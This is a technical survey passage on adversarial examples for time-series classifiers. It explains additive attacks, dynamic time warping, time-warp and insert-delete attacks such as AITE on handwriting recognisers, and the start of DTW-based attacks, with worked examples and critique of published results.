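# Adversarial examples for time series and other sequences, made by warps and other structured transformations

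## Sequence classifiers, adversarial examples and the trouble with added noise

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a trained model gives a wrong output although the correct label has not changed. Researchers first described such inputs for image recognition in the early 2010s, when they found that changes too small for a person to see could make a neural network misclassify a photograph. Models that take sequences as input have the same weakness. A sequence here means any ordered series of values, such as a heart trace, a sound recording, the path of a pen or a household's electricity use over a day.

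Attacks on images mostly add noise, changing each pixel by its own small amount. Noise also fools sequence models, but it often shows as jitter on a smooth curve, and sometimes it changes what the signal means. Researchers have therefore turned to structured transformations, which apply a rule to the sequence as a whole. The rule may speed up one stretch and slow down another (a time warp), insert and delete points, or pass the values through a fitted function.

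### Inputs, classifiers and the definition

A sequence with $n$ channels and $T$ time steps is a table of numbers, $X \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times T}$, with one row per channel and one column per step. A day of electricity readings at two-minute intervals has one channel and 720 steps. A wrist sensor that records acceleration along three axes has three channels.

A classifier $F_\theta$ with learned parameters $\theta$ takes such a table and computes a score, called a logit, for each possible label. A final step turns the logits into probabilities, and the classifier outputs the most probable label, such as "normal rhythm" for a heart trace or "kettle" for a stretch of power readings. Training lowers a loss $J(\theta, X, y)$, which is large when the model gives the correct label $y$ little probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows whether a small increase or a small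 decrease in each value of the table would raise the loss. Most attacks start from that gradient.

Much of the research on time-series classifiers uses two public collections of datasets, the UCR archive and its multi-channel counterpart, the UEA archive. *GENADA* (2026), a paper on an attack framework, credits the two with making it possible to compare methods reliably.

Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, give the usual formal definition. An altered sequence $X_{adv}$ is an adversarial example of $X$ if

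$$DIST(X_{adv}, X) \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad F_\theta(X) \ne F_\theta(X_{adv}).$$

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) also requires the model to have classified the original correctly. Without that condition, mistakes the model was already making would count as successful attacks.

The formula contains no term for the correct label of the altered sequence. The distance bound stands in for it, on the assumption that a competent judge would give $X$ and $X_{adv}$ the same label if they are close enough. A poorly chosen distance admits sequences whose meaning has changed and excludes harmless variants that the model misclassifies.

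### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients. Carlini and Wagner (2016) assume this access in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and call the assumption conservative and realistic, because an attacker without such access can often train a substitute model and attack that. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the attack on a substitute, or surrogate, and tries it on a model they cannot inspect. This works because different networks trained for the same task tend to misclassify the same altered inputs. An attacker with a level of access between these two cannot see inside the model but can send it inputs and observe its outputs.

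A targeted attack tries to make the classifier output a particular wrong label, rather than just any wrong label. Some target labels are harder to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. The choice of target can change the success rate a great deal, so a success rate for targeted attacks is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers chose the targets.

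### The additive attacks that serve as baselines

Additive attacks measure the size of a change with a norm. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, the $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the $L_0$ norm is the number of values changed.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, move every value by the same amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

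$$X_{adv} = X + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(\theta, X, y)\big).$$

Their explanation of why such a crude step works is also relevant to sequences. Take a single linear unit with $N$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the unit's output moves by $\epsilon m N$. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same size changes the output far less, because its contributions cancel on average. If this explanation is right, a long recording should be easier to attack than a short one.

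Kurakin and colleagues took the same step many times over with a smaller step size $\alpha$. This is the basic iterative method (BIM):

$$X_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{X,\epsilon}\big\{X_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(\theta, X_k, y))\big\}.$$

Clipping moves any value that differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$ back to that limit. In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the target label and subtracts the step to reduce that loss.

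Projected gradient descent (PGD) generalises BIM. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as finding the change $\delta$ in an allowed set $S$ that makes the loss largest, $\max_{\delta \in S} J(\theta, X + \delta, y)$. PGD projects the result back onto $S$ after each gradient step. When $S$ is the $L_\infty$ box, this projection is the same as BIM's clipping, but Mądry and colleagues start from random points inside the box and repeat the run. They restarted it 100,000 times on each of several small images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture covers only the set they searched, so it gives no reason to think that a model that withstands PGD in an $L_\infty$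 box will also withstand a time warp that lies outside it. They named richer notions of similarity as a direction for future work.

Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW) turns the problem round. FGSM, BIM and PGD fix a budget and look for the most damage within it, whereas CW looks for the smallest change that reaches a target label $t$:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(X + \delta), \qquad f(X') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(X')_i - Z(X')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

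Here $Z$ denotes the logits. The term $f$ falls to zero once the target label's logit reaches the highest of the others, and a positive $\kappa$ requires the target's logit to exceed them by at least $\kappa$. The constant $c$ sets the trade-off between making the attack succeed and keeping the perturbation small, and a binary search finds a small value of $c$ for which the attack still succeeds. The method is orders of magnitude slower than FGSM because each trial value of $c$ needs a full optimisation run.

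These attacks are old, but *GENADA* (2026) still lists FGSM, its iterated form and PGD as standard baselines.

### The move from images to time series

Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues ran the first broad test on time series in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019). They found only one earlier attack on a time-series classifier, which targeted a nearest-neighbour method on a single simulated dataset. They ran FGSM and BIM against a residual network (ResNet), then among the most accurate classifiers for such data, on all 85 datasets in the UCR archive at the time. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, FGSM lowered the network's accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%.

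On spectrographs of coffee beans, which the classifier had to sort into cheap Robusta and more expensive Arabica, FGSM reduced accuracy from 100% to 50%, the level expected from guessing between two classes. On recordings of engine noise, BIM could push accuracy almost to zero with a larger budget, while FGSM became less effective as its single step grew. The altered sequences also transferred to a second network with a different architecture, which the attack had not used. Its accuracy fell by 38.2% on the FGSM sequences and 42.8% on the BIM ones.

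Three of the six datasets that were hardest to attack were simulated. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that people had designed the classes in these datasets to look different, so small changes could not make them hard to tell apart. Short sequences were also hard to attack. ItalyPowerDemand has only 24 steps per sequence, and both attacks needed an $\epsilon$ of 0.3 or more on the plotted example. This fits the linear explanation, in which a longer input gives the attacker more values to change.

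The experiment did not test the second half of the definition, that the correct label stays the same. The researchers measured accuracy and assumed that changes of this size preserve the label, without having anyone judge the altered curves. That assumption had seemed safe enough for photographs, but it soon looked doubtful for curves.

### Jitter on a smooth curve

Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, compare changing one point of a time series to changing a whole row or column of pixels in an image. A few odd pixels are easy to miss in a photograph because it has so many, but a kink in a plotted curve stands out because the curve is a single line.

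FGSM is especially bad in this respect because its sign function discards the size of the gradient, so every value moves by exactly $\epsilon$. Where the gradient keeps the same sign, the curve jumps to a new level and stays there, and where the sign alternates, the curve gains a sawtooth pattern. Gu and colleagues show such level shifts, which look like square waves laid over the signal. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019) had already reported that PGD leaves physiologically implausible square-wave artefacts on heart traces, and its remedy is to make the added change smooth.

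Gu and colleagues instead concentrate the noise on the short stretch of the signal that best separates one class from the others. They then filter out the low frequencies, on the view that fine oscillation is harder to see than a shift in level. Their attack matched the success of existing attacks with a change about 17.4% smaller in $L_2$ norm, but that norm does not measure how noticeable the change is to people.

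*ECGadv* (2019) provides better evidence on that point because it tested human judgement. Online raters compared altered heart traces, and most found a change chosen for smoothness less noticeable than one chosen for a small $L_2$ norm. Three cardiologists then labelled a shuffled set of 48 traces, made from twelve originals, and gave every altered trace the same label as its original. This is a small test on one kind of signal, but I would put more weight on it than on any norm.

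The cardiologists' readings probably stayed the same because most of the change fell in the valleys of the trace, while they judged rhythm by the intervals between peaks. They attributed the small irregularities to instrument noise.

Added noise is a reasonable test when the sensor itself produces noise, since a model ought to withstand it. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) tests a classifier that slides a window along beam-loss signals from a particle accelerator. In the one recording used for the demonstration, a single change within a realistic noise limit, spread over consecutive windows, flipped the classifier's output from one state of the crystal to another. Signals without such sensor noise lack this justification, and *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) criticizes most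 attacks for still adding perturbations that may not suit all time series.

### A harmless delay and a large distance

Two sequences can also be far apart in norm and still mean the same thing. Suppose a heartbeat arrives a fraction of a second late. Its shape is the same and a doctor would read it the same way, but a norm compares the two recordings step by step, so the peak of one is compared with the flat line of the other. For a one-step delay, the squared Euclidean distance is, apart from the ends, the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring values, so it is largest for steep signals, in which a peak is easiest to recognise. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small temporal change raises the norm distance from 0.2 to 1.4 without changing the meaning. Belkhouja and colleagues note that on some data the noise an attack needs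 is as large as the distance between sequences of different classes.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) is the usual repair. It lets a step in one sequence match an earlier or later step in the other, provided the order stays the same, and takes the cheapest matching. For sequences $X$ and $Z$ of length $T$, one fills a cost matrix $C$ from the top left corner:

$$C_{i,j} = \min\big(C_{i-1,j-1},\; C_{i-1,j},\; C_{i,j-1}\big) + d(X_i, Z_j).$$

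The first cell is $C_{1,1} = d(X_1, Z_1)$, and cells outside the matrix count as infinite. The function $d$ compares two time steps, each of which is a column of values when the series have several channels. The last cell, $C_{T,T}$, is the DTW distance. Liu and colleagues raise the differences to a power and take a root at the end, so DTW distances from different papers are not always on the same scale.

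Take $X = (0,0,1,0)$ and $Z = (0,1,0,0)$, the same spike one step apart, and let $d$ be the squared difference. Step by step, the sequences disagree at the second and third positions, which gives a squared Euclidean distance of 2. The cost matrix looks like this, with the cheapest route in bold:

| | $Z_1 = 0$ | $Z_2 = 1$ | $Z_3 = 0$ | $Z_4 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 = 0$ | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
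| $X_2 = 0$ | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_3 = 1$ | 1 | **0** | 1 | 2 |
| $X_4 = 0$ | 1 | 1 | **0** | **0** |

The key cell is $C_{3,2}$, which compares the two spikes. Their values are equal, so $d$ is 0. The smallest of the three neighbouring cells is $C_{2,1} = 0$, so $C_{3,2}$ is also 0. The last cell, which gives the DTW distance, is 0 as well.

The bold cells form the alignment path $(1,1), (2,1), (3,2), (4,3), (4,4)$. An alignment path must begin at $(1,1)$ and end at $(T,T)$, and each move increases one or both indices by one. Here the first value of $Z$ matches two steps of $X$, and the last value of $X$ matches two steps of $Z$, so the path has five pairs although the sequences have length four. The diagonal path $(1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (4,4)$ is also allowed, and the squared differences along it sum to 2, the squared Euclidean distance. DTW takes the smallest such sum over all alignment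 paths, so it can never exceed the squared Euclidean distance.

Any altered sequence of the same length is the original plus some displacement. In this example, the displacement from $Z$ to $X$ is $(0,-1,1,0)$, which has an $L_\infty$ norm of 1. With the budget of 0.1 that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used, the additive attacks FGSM, BIM and PGD could not reach $X$, though they could visibly perturb all four values.

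DTW has a weakness too, because it can assign a distance of zero to two different sequences. If it can match any step with any other, it penalizes long delays no more than short ones, even though timing is sometimes part of a sequence's meaning. The cardiologists in *ECGadv* read rhythm from the gaps between peaks, so a warp that stretched some of those gaps might produce a DTW distance near zero and still change the diagnosis.

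A warping window reduces the problem by letting steps $i$ and $j$ match only if $|i - j| \le w$, where $w$ is the size of the window. This confines the path to a band around the diagonal. In the example, the distance is still 0 with a window of 1, but returns to 2 with a window of 0, which permits only the diagonal. If the spike had moved two steps, a window of 1 would have prevented the two peaks from matching, and the distance would again be 2. The right width depends on how much delay is harmless in the signal, and no formula determines that.

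To test robustness beyond added noise, a tester first chooses a structured transformation and runs it against the model. The tester then collects examples that differ from one another, because many versions of one failure reveal little more than the first. Next, the tester checks that each altered sequence could pass as a real recording and still deserves its original label. It is worth measuring how often the model fails, and training it on the examples that passed, only after this check.

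## Changing when things happen: time warps and insert-and-delete edits

A time warp turns an original signal $x(t)$ into

$$x'(t) = x\big(t + u(t)\big),$$

where the offset $u(t)$ may differ from moment to moment. (The prime marks the altered signal, not a derivative.) To find the new value at time $t$, one reads the old signal at time $t + u(t)$. A negative offset reads an earlier value, so whatever happens in that stretch now happens later. The spike that moved from $(0,1,0,0)$ to $(0,0,1,0)$ in the DTW example is a warp with offsets $(0,-1,-1,0)$: the new sequence reads the old one at steps 1, 1, 2 and 4.

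Because a warp only re-reads existing values, it cannot push the signal outside its original range. Additive attacks need clipping to guarantee that.

### Keeping events in order

The reading position $\gamma(t) = t + u(t)$ has to increase with $t$. If it fell anywhere, the altered signal would run backwards for a stretch. For example, the signal $(0,2,4,4,0)$ rises and then drops. Reading it at steps 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 gives $(0,4,2,4,0)$, which has a dip that the original doesn't, so the attacker is producing jitter again.

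Lohit, Wang and Turaga (2019), in *Temporal Transformer Networks*, state the conditions formally. They were not attacking anything. They built a module that re-times recordings of human movement before a classifier receives them, so that fast and slow performances of the same action line up. With time scaled to run from 0 to 1, a valid warp satisfies

$$\gamma(0) = 0, \qquad \gamma(1) = 1, \qquad \gamma(t_1) < \gamma(t_2) \text{ whenever } t_1 < t_2.$$

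The two end conditions keep the start and finish of the recording in place. The inequality keeps the poses in order, because reordering them would change the action. The spike example doesn't quite satisfy the inequality, because it reads step 1 twice. Allowing equal positions would permit such pauses, as DTW does. Order also matters in records of discrete events, and *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes* (2025) chooses timing noise that keeps the altered timestamps in chronological order.

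Evidence from images suggests that a penalty on uneven offsets is not enough to prevent reversals. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that an attack moving pixels along a flow field tended to swap pixels locally in certain regions, regardless of the weight on the smoothness penalty. On a curve, such swaps would show as kinks, so it is safer to construct the warp in a way that rules out reversals.

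The simplest construction adds up positive steps. Lohit and colleagues start from an unconstrained vector $v$ with one entry per time step, the first of them zero. They divide $v$ by its length, square each entry and take the running total:

$$\dot\gamma_i = \frac{v_i^2}{\sum_k v_k^2}, \qquad \gamma(t) = T \sum_{i=1}^{t} \dot\gamma_i.$$

The normalised squares are non-negative and sum to one, so their running total goes from 0 to 1 without ever falling. On a grid numbered from 1 to $T$, multiplying the total by $T-1$ and adding 1 gives reading positions that start at 1 and end at $T$. With $v = (0,1,1,2,2)$, the squares sum to 10, and the running total of the normalised squares is $(0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 1)$. The reading positions are $(1, 1.4, 1.8, 3.4, 5)$ and the offsets are $(0, -0.6, -1.2, -0.6, 0)$. If all the entries after the first are equal, the warp leaves the sequence unchanged. An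 optimiser can change $v$ freely without producing a reversal, though a zero after the first entry produces a pause.

*Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis* (2023) obtains valid warps in another way, by integrating a velocity function. Each moment moves along the time axis at a speed set by its current position. One moment can never overtake another, because they would have the same speed where they met, so the moments stay in order. The velocity function is made of straight segments joined end to end, and applying several such warps in succession gives more complex re-timings without dividing the axis into finer pieces. Lohit and colleagues note that applying two valid warps in succession gives another valid warp, and that every valid warp has an inverse. An attacker can therefore build a large warp from small ones, but there is also a valid warp that undoes it.

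### The gradient of a warp

A reading position such as 1.4 falls between recorded steps, so linear interpolation estimates the value there as 60% of the value at step 1 plus 40% of the value at step 2. The warp just calculated turns $(0,2,4,4,0)$ into $(0, 0.8, 1.6, 4, 0)$, which rises more slowly at first but drops at the same time as before.

Interpolation also lets an optimiser train the warp using gradients. If the reading position 1.4 moves by a small amount $h$, the output changes by $h$ times the difference between the two neighbouring values, which is $2h$ here. The chain rule combines that slope with the classifier's gradient and carries the result back through the running total to $v$. The interpolated line has a corner and no single slope at whole-numbered positions, but gradient methods tolerate this. Lohit and colleagues trained their module and the classifier together to lower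 the classification loss. An attacker would hold the classifier fixed and change $v$ to raise the loss.

For small offsets one can work out by hand where such an attack will act. Let $\dot{x}(t)$ be the slope of the original signal. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$x'(t) = x\big(t + u(t)\big) \approx x(t) + u(t)\,\dot{x}(t).$$

To first order, then, a small warp is an additive perturbation of size $u(t)\,\dot{x}(t)$. Write $g_t$ for the input gradient, the derivative of the loss $J$ with respect to the value at step $t$. Substituting the perturbation into the loss gives

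$$J(x') \approx J(x) + \sum_t g_t\,\dot{x}_t\,u_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial u_t}\bigg|_{u=0} = g_t\,\dot{x}_t.$$

The gradient with respect to the offset is the input gradient times the signal's slope. Where the signal is flat, the slope is zero, so a small offset does nothing, however sensitive the classifier is at that step.

To first order, FGSM raises the loss by $\epsilon \sum_t |g_t|$, while a warp with offsets of at most $w$ steps raises it by at most $w \sum_t |g_t\,\dot{x}_t|$. This bound is the increase FGSM would achieve if its budget at step $t$ were $w|\dot{x}_t|$, which is larger where the curve is steeper. For example, a sine wave of height 1 with 50 samples per cycle has a slope of at most $2\pi/50$, or about 0.126 per step. An offset of two steps changes the steepest values by about 0.25 and the values at the peaks by only about 0.03. The first-order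 formula gives zero change at the peaks, so the 0.03 is approximation error.

With several channels, the gradient for $u_t$ is the sum of the products over all channels, $\sum_c g_{c,t}\,\dot{x}_{c,t}$, so contributions from different channels can cancel. Each offset moves every channel together, which keeps them synchronised, as they would be in a real recording. It also means that a warp of a three-axis wrist recording has a third as many adjustable numbers as an additive attack on it.

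The order condition limits how far an attacker can follow this gradient. If all offsets are smaller than half a step, neighbouring reading positions can't cross, so any combination of signs is allowed. Larger offsets can conflict. For example, an offset of $+1$ at one step and $-1$ at the next would read the two values in reverse. The attacker then needs the running-total construction to keep the positions in order. Flat stretches become useful here, because delaying a peak means squeezing whatever follows it into less time, and a flat stretch can be squeezed without changing its values.

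### Published attacks that bend the axes

The image version of this idea is well established. Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, deform a picture by moving the positions at which its pixels are read. They take the difference $f$ between the logit of a wrong label and the logit of the correct one, which is negative as long as the classifier is right. They then calculate how $f$ responds to a small shift at each pixel. The answer is the input gradient times the slope of the image, the two-dimensional form of the formula above. The attack takes the smallest deformation, in the least-squares sense, that would bring $f$ to zero if $f$ were linear, smooths it with a Gaussian filter, applies it and repeats until the label changes. With one time axis in place of two image axes, and before smoothing, a single step would be

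$$u_t = -\frac{f(x)}{\sum_s a_s^2}\,a_t, \qquad a_t = \sum_c \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{c,t}}\,\dot{x}_{c,t}.$$

The attack fooled two standard networks on 98.94% and 99.78% of the ImageNet photographs they had classified correctly. The largest shift in each altered image averaged about 0.6 pixels. On small images of handwritten digits, the largest shift averaged a little over one pixel, but the $L_\infty$ change averaged about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, while additive attacks are usually limited to 0.1 to 0.3. Alaifari and colleagues also attacked digit classifiers trained on PGD examples. PGD then succeeded on fewer than 6% of images for both networks, while the deformations succeeded on 6.67% for one and 20.35% for the other, so resistance to noise only partly carried over to deformations.

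*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) had already optimised a flow field by differentiating through interpolation, and it penalised local distortion instead of the norm of the pixel changes.

Few if any published attacks do the same to a sequence classifier, using a pure time warp and its gradient. In 2022 Belkhouja and colleagues found little principled work on attacks for time series, and observed that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, who tested FGSM, had not considered warping or time shifts. *GENADA*, from August 2026, covers gradient methods, smoothness constraints and trained generators in its review of attacks on sequence data, but not time warps. This gap is odd because the components needed for such an attack have been available since 2019.

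To build the attack from those parts, a tester freezes the classifier, starts from the $v$ that leaves the sequence unchanged, and takes gradient steps through the interpolation to raise the loss. The tester also needs to cap $|u_t|$, because the order condition alone would allow a heartbeat to shift across half the recording. The cap plays the same role as the warping window in DTW. How often such an attack would succeed against current time-series models is an open question.

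### AITE: inserting and deleting points

The best-documented re-timing attack, Adversarial Iterative Temporal Editing (AITE), adds or removes whole points instead of applying smooth offsets. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (Tamura, Iwana and Lee) presents it for online handwriting, where a recogniser receives the successive coordinates of the pen tip rather than a picture of the finished character. AITE adds points where the sequence gives the recogniser little evidence for the correct label and removes them where it gives the most.

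To locate that evidence, the attack uses Grad-CAM, a method for explaining a network's output. A convolutional network converts the input into a set of channels, each of which responds to some pattern along the sequence. Let $A^k_\tau$ be the response of channel $k$ at position $\tau$, let $L$ be the number of positions, and let $z_y$ be the logit of the correct label. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight and adds up the weighted responses:

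$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\tau=1}^{L} \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial A^k_\tau}, \qquad s_\tau = \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_\tau.$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ is large if a stronger response in channel $k$ would raise the correct label's logit. The salience $s_\tau$ is therefore high where channels that favour the correct label respond strongly. Pooling layers may have shortened the sequence, so the attack interpolates the salience back to the input's length. AITE keeps the negative scores that standard Grad-CAM replaces with zero, because it could not choose the least useful interval if several were tied at zero.

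One round of the attack then goes as follows.

1. Compute the salience of every time step for the correct label.
2. Find the pair of neighbouring steps with the lowest average salience and insert their midpoint between them.
3. Find the single step with the highest salience, leaving out the two endpoints and the point just inserted, and delete it.
4. Run the classifier on the result. Stop if the label has changed or the number of rounds has reached a limit $K$; otherwise begin another round.

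Each round adds one point and removes one, so the length stays the same and the altered sequence fits any model that accepted the original.

Take $(0,2,4,4,0)$ again, and suppose the salience is $(0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6)$. The first two steps have the lowest average salience of any adjacent pair, 0.15, so the attack inserts their midpoint and gets $(0,1,2,4,4,0)$. The fourth step of the original has the highest salience, so the attack deletes the second 4, which leaves $(0,1,2,4,0)$. The squared Euclidean distance between the old and new sequences is $1 + 4 = 5$. Their DTW distance, with squared differences, is only 1, because every value except the inserted one has an exact match.

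The edit is a coarse time warp. The new sequence takes its values from positions 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 of the old one, so the signal slows down at the insertion and jumps ahead at the deletion. Every point between the insertion and the deletion moves by one step. If the insertion is near the start of a 50-step character and the deletion is near its end, one round shifts almost the whole character by a fiftieth of its duration.

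These edits barely change how the character looks. An inserted midpoint lies on the straight line between its neighbours, so the drawn stroke is unchanged. A deletion replaces two short segments with one, which cuts off any corner they formed. But the recogniser receives a sequence in which the pen moves slowly through the uninformative parts of the character and quickly through the parts that identify it.

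### How well the edits work and transfer

Tamura and colleagues tested AITE on three sets of characters from Unipen (digits, capitals and lower-case letters), each character resampled to 50 points. They also used CASIA-OLHWDB, a collection of Chinese characters with 3,755 classes, 300 writers and 224,559 test samples of varying length. The attack had full access to a surrogate model, a one-dimensional convolutional network (CNN). It was designed without using the three target models and without any feedback from them: another CNN, a recurrent network that runs through the sequence in both directions (BLSTM), and a Transformer. Each altered character was submitted once to each target. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after AITE.

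| Dataset | Surrogate CNN | Unseen CNN | Unseen BLSTM | Unseen Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unipen digits | 98.9 → 25.5 | 98.8 → 58.2 | 98.8 → 70.2 | 98.2 → 68.8 |
| Unipen capitals | 98.1 → 15.0 | 97.5 → 61.8 | 97.7 → 60.3 | 95.5 → 65.0 |
| Unipen lower case | 97.1 → 18.4 | 97.7 → 70.5 | 96.5 → 59.7 | 94.8 → 62.0 |
| CASIA | 95.0 → 29.2 | 94.8 → 52.5 | 96.5 → 53.6 | 96.3 → 47.9 |

Additive attacks show the opposite pattern. On CASIA, CW reduced the surrogate's accuracy to 0.71%, far below AITE's 29.2%, but it left the unseen Transformer at 93.0% and the BLSTM at 90.5%. CW is therefore the better choice for an attacker who has the model, but AITE works much better when the attacker has to guess at it. AITE had the strongest effect of the eight attacks on every unseen model except the CNN on lower-case letters, where a variant of FGSM with momentum and a gradient smoothed over time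 reduced accuracy to 68.9%, compared with 70.5% for AITE.

Part of CW's poor transfer comes from its settings. Tamura and colleagues ran it with a confidence of zero ($\kappa = 0$), so its examples only just change the surrogate's label, with no margin for differences in another model. But AITE also stops as soon as the surrogate's label flips, and its examples still transfer. A more serious problem is that the attacks' budgets weren't comparable. Seven of the eight attacks were additive, and all of those except CW could move a coordinate by at most 0.1 on Unipen and 0.03 on CASIA, on a scale from $-1$ to 1. AITE is restricted only by the limit $K$, and Tamura and colleagues don't give its value. By their image-similarity scores, AITE's characters stayed closer to the originals than those of most additive attacks, so the comparison is less uneven than the missing limit suggests.

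Tamura and colleagues also state that AITE transfers better to the unseen CNN than to the other architectures, which they attribute to the similarity between CNNs. Their results support this only for digits. On capitals the BLSTM's accuracy ended up slightly below the CNN's, and on lower-case letters the CNN held up best of the three. On CASIA the CNN lost the least accuracy, 42.3 points, compared with 42.9 for the BLSTM and 48.4 for the Transformer, which has the least in common with the surrogate. A tester should not expect a different architecture to offer protection.

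The text also overstates AITE's lead in one comparison. It describes the smoothed FGSM variant as the strongest additive attack on CASIA, but the reported accuracies make it the weakest against all three unseen models. The best additive result against the unseen CNN was CW's 74.4%, so AITE's lead there is about 22 points rather than 37. Its lead against the BLSTM and the Transformer is still at least 36 points.

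The edits transfer between models, but the reason is less certain. Tamura and colleagues argue that salience picks out the parts of a character that any competent model must rely on. It may also be that none of the models had been trained on characters with such uneven pen speed, so any re-timing of this size would have caused errors. Testing the same number of random edits would help separate the two explanations. The published comparison is instead between salience and another informed criterion, the magnitude of the input gradient at each time step.

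Edits chosen by salience lowered accuracy more than edits chosen by gradient in every case. On the digits, salience reduced accuracy to 25.5% for the surrogate, 58.2% for the unseen CNN and 70.2% for the BLSTM, compared with 64.6%, 76.8% and 88.8% for gradient. On capitals, the difference was small for the unseen CNN (61.8% against 64.8%) but large for the surrogate (15.0% against 50.1%). Tamura and colleagues attribute the difference to the placement of the edits, which gradient magnitudes spread over the character and salience concentrates in the region that matters.

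The small-warp formula suggests another reason. The magnitude of the gradient measures how strongly the loss would react if a point moved in the worst possible direction, but a re-timed point can move only along the pen's path. The effect of re-timing therefore depends on the signed product of the gradient and the slope, and a point with a large gradient at right angles to the stroke is a poor place to edit. The comparison shows that salience beats a crude use of the gradient, but not whether it would beat a score built from gradient and slope.

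Some characters changed class after a single round, which adds one point and removes one. Tamura and colleagues show examples that look nearly identical to the originals, and conclude that classifying such characters correctly relies on a single time step. That may be right, but a single round also shifts every point between the insertion and the deletion by one step, so the model may instead be sensitive to a slight delay across much of the character. Deleting the point and inserting its replacement right beside it would distinguish between these explanations.

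### When re-timing is the right test

Re-timing suits signals whose speed varies in ordinary use without affecting the label. Lohit and colleagues list the usual causes of this variation in movement data: recordings that begin at different points in the action, sensors with different sampling rates, and people who move at different speeds. Two recordings of someone putting on a jacket can therefore have quite different curves. Pen strokes vary in the same way. A model that fails on moderate re-timing of such data is likely to fail on some real users too.

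The signal must also be sampled often enough for interpolated values to be believable. Lohit and colleagues consider 20 frames per second ample for most recordings of human actions. When data is sparse, interpolation produces values that the sensor might never have recorded, and deleting one point can remove a whole event.

Re-timing is riskier when the meaning of the data depends on timing, as it does with heartbeats and household electricity readings. Moving an evening peak in electricity use to the early morning, for example, may make the readings indicate a different household. A tester can still use small warps on such data if someone who knows the signal caps the offsets.

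Preprocessing may defeat the attack. Many ways of re-timing a pen stroke trace the same line, and a recogniser that first respaces the points at equal distances along that line would map nearly all of them to the same input. AITE would then change only the corners that its deletions cut off. Tamura and colleagues left defences to future work, so how much accuracy respacing would restore is unknown. A tester should therefore run the attack on the complete system, including any resampling, rather than on the network alone. The module built by Lohit and colleagues has a similar aim for movement data, since it would ideally bring two recordings that differ only by a warp to the same form. But they train it for accuracy on ordinary recordings, which doesn't guarantee that it would do this for a warp chosen to cause an error. Yamashita and Iwana (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Time Series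 Neural Networks from Adversarial Attacks*, proposed using warping itself as a defence.

Some inputs are hard to attack by re-timing because of their shape. Among the digits, "1" and "5" were the hardest for AITE to turn into another class, and "6", "8" and "9" were the easiest. Tamura and colleagues attribute this to the simple strokes of "1" and "5", which are hard to move to another class without distorting the drawing. The points of a straight "1", for example, stay on the same line however unevenly they are spaced. Similarly, if two classes of signal differ only in the height of a peak, a warp can move or widen the peak but cannot raise it, so a model can pass every re-timing test and still be fooled by a small change in amplitude.

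## Searching for adversarial examples within a DTW distance

Unlike a time warp, an attack that limits the DTW distance between the original and altered sequences can change values as well as their timing. In 2022, Belkhouja and colleagues published DTW-AR (Dynamic Time Warping for Adversarial Robustness), a targeted white-box attack of this kind on neural networks.

Four years earlier, in *Adversarial sample crafting for time series classification with elastic similarity measures* (2018), Oregi, Del Ser and colleagues had attacked nearest-neighbour classifiers that compare series by DTW. Such a classifier gives a series the label of the closest training series, so its output jumps between labels and provides no useful gradient for an attack. Oregi and colleagues therefore attacked a smoothed version, which turns the DTW distances to the training series into a probability for each label.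 To differentiate a DTW distance, they found the optimal alignment path and differentiated the cost along it. They also tried a heuristic search that balanced the size of the distortion against the chance of confusing the classifier. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found no other attack that preceded their own, and they objected to this one because nearest-neighbour methods were no longer the state of the art.

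*Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2019) trains a student network to imitate the target model and uses the student to create the attack. Belkhouja and colleagues criticise that method for reaching only a few of the possible target labels and for failing on many inputs.

### CW with a differentiable DTW

The direct approach is to take CW and replace its norm with DTW. For an original $X$ and an altered sequence $Z$, the attacker lowers

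$$\mathcal{L}(Z) = f(Z) + DTW(X, Z),$$

where $f$ is CW's label loss. Belkhouja and colleagues write its floor as a negative number $\rho$ in place of $-\kappa$. Once the target's logit leads all the others by $|\rho|$, only the distance term has a gradient.

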